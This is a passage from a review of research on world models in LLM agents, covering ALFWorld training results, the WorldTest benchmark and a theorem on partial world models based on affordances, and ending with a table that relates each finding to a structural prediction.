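In August 2026, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, compared training in prediction with training in action. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters, in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds and uses household objects. They trained the model to predict what the game would show after an action, to complete tasks, or both:

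| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| Prediction, by imitating the exact text of the next state | 3.5% |
| Prediction, with a reward for getting the meaning right | 32.7% |
| Tasks only | 78.3% |
| Prediction with a reward, then tasks | 84.4% |

Xu and colleagues found that learning to predict the next state helped a model act, but only when its predictions were rewarded for their meaning. Learning to act did not help it predict. On 512 held-out moves, a model trained only on tasks was more uncertain about the next state than it had been before any training. A model that learned to predict first kept most of its improvement in prediction after training on tasks.

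The changes to the model's weights suggest that the two abilities are partly separate. The changes from both kinds of training responded to similar features of the input. When the researchers kept only the part of the later task-training changes that lay along the prediction training's 500 leading input directions, the model still completed 81.6 per cent of tasks. When they kept only the part along its 500 leading output directions, the model completed 58.6 per cent. Removing those output directions from the task-training changes did not reduce the model's success.

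Success rose by about 60 percentage points while prediction got worse, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that competence requires a world model. The researchers measured how well the language model could write out the next state without reasoning first. Task training rewards useful actions, so a language model could lose some of its ability to describe outcomes while still choosing actions that depend on them. Nobody recovered the world model implied by its choices, which might have improved.

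The competence premise wasn't met either. If every task was achievable, the model trained only on tasks had an average failure rate of about 0.22. Each run also set only one household task, and some objects in the rooms were hidden from the agent. The result still counts modestly against the stronger claim that learning to act well produces a general internal simulator that the agent can use for other purposes.

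### Scoring a model through new tasks

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced WorldTest in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. An agent first explores an environment without a reward or time limit, and can reset it at any time. It then faces a new task in a modified version of that environment. WorldTest scores only the agent's behaviour there and does not ask it to write out predictions.

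The researchers applied this to 43 small grid worlds, 17 of them with random outcomes. Each world has three tasks: choose the correct contents for a hidden part of a scene, notice when a rule changes, and bring part of the grid into a specified arrangement. They tested 517 people and five language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better than the models in every world and on every kind of task.

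However, the human score overstates how well a typical person did. About 20 people tried each problem, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of their scores, so a pass-or-fail problem could count as solved even if only about a quarter of them had solved it. Each model had one attempt. The models are also now out of date, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

The differences in how people and models explored may be more useful. Resets and doing nothing each made up about 12.5 per cent of the distinct actions people tried, but together they made up less than 7 per cent for any model. People often replayed similar moves after a reset, as one would to check a hypothesis. The models also tended to keep using a rule they had inferred even when new observations contradicted it.

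WorldTest can't be used to test whether competence requires a world model, because it measures the model by success on new tasks. A researcher would need to measure competence and the world model separately. WorldTest's tasks aren't diagnostic goals, but the planning tasks could be a starting point for designing some. The researchers have the program behind each world, so they could calculate the best achievable score and then ask the agent to bet on the results of its actions.

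### A theorem for part of the world

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, proved a theorem about partial world models in agents that are competent only at certain actions. A partial world model covers only affordances, which are actions that work as intended in the present state. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when the gripper is next to the block but not when it is across the room. An action can also be a whole manoeuvre, such as "put the red block on the blue one".

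The premise is softer than that of Richens and colleagues. For any goal up to a given depth, the agent's chance of success may fall short of the best achievable chance by more than a limit r, but only with probability q or less. Here r is the difference between the two chances, not a fraction of the best one. The agent must still be deterministic, and every state must be reachable from every other. With N attempts per diagnostic goal, the error in the implied model stays within

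½√[(1 + r) ÷ (N(1 − r))] + ε

except with a probability of at most ρ^(Nε) ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ = 2√[q(1 − q)] and q is below ½. If r is 0.1 and q is 0.05, the error is at most about 0.28 with 25 attempts and 0.10 with 100, both with 95 per cent confidence. In the sharper version of the formula, the first term is 0 for actions with a certain outcome, such as turns on a street map. The remaining error then comes only from the goals on which the agent breaks the limit.

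The main weakness is the assumption that such lapses are independent across goals. A mistaken belief usually causes several related lapses. If the courier thinks crossings succeed with probability 0.8 instead of 0.7, it will bet wrongly at both k = 18 and k = 19 when it has 25 attempts. An agent could also be excellent on 95 per cent of goals and wrong about everything involving one action. The theorem would then give false confidence about that action. A tester would need to check whether lapses cluster before using the formula.

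Khetarpal and colleagues describe the goals as conditioned on language, but the proof uses the same formal goals as the original theorem. The proof doesn't depend on how a person words an instruction, so it establishes nothing specific to language models.

Their experiments illustrate a different benefit of partial models. In a simulation, a robot arm had to move coloured blocks close together. A language model predicted the result of each move, and a simple search used those predictions to choose what to do. In one version, the language model first listed the moves that seemed possible, and the search considered only those. With three blocks, the robot finished in five steps on average with this list, but never finished within ten without one. With a correct list written by the researchers, it took two steps. With seven blocks, the average reward was 0.21 with the model's own list and −0.84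 without one.

Each average comes from only four runs, and the search was limited to four simulated attempts. The results suggest that ruling out impossible moves makes planning easier, which is useful but doesn't test the theorem. The researchers asked the language model for predictions directly, so they didn't need to recover a world model from its choices, and they didn't measure r or q.

### How the findings bear on the structural prediction

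| Finding | Bearing on the structural prediction | Was competence measured in the required form? |
|---|---|---|
| Othello network represents the board | Doesn't bear on it directly; the evidence concerns the present state | No; only legal moves, with no stated goals |
| Shortest-route taxi networks have poor maps and fail on detours | Fits loosely, since a wrong implied map should lead to failures | Partly; the best score is known, but the goals have a depth of 1 |
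| Random-walk taxi network has a good map but fails on hard detours | Doesn't contradict it; a network can have a model without being reliable | Partly, in the same way |
| Orbit network doesn't learn Newtonian force | Doesn't bear on it; the network predicts the next state well | No; it has no actions or goals |
| Task training improves action but worsens prediction in ALFWorld | Doesn't contradict it, but counts modestly against the stronger claim about internal models | No; only average success on household tasks |
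| People outperform 2025 models on WorldTest | Doesn't bear on it; there is no separate measure of the model | No |
| Listing possible moves helps a tabletop robot plan | Doesn't bear on it; the language model supplies the predictions directly | No |
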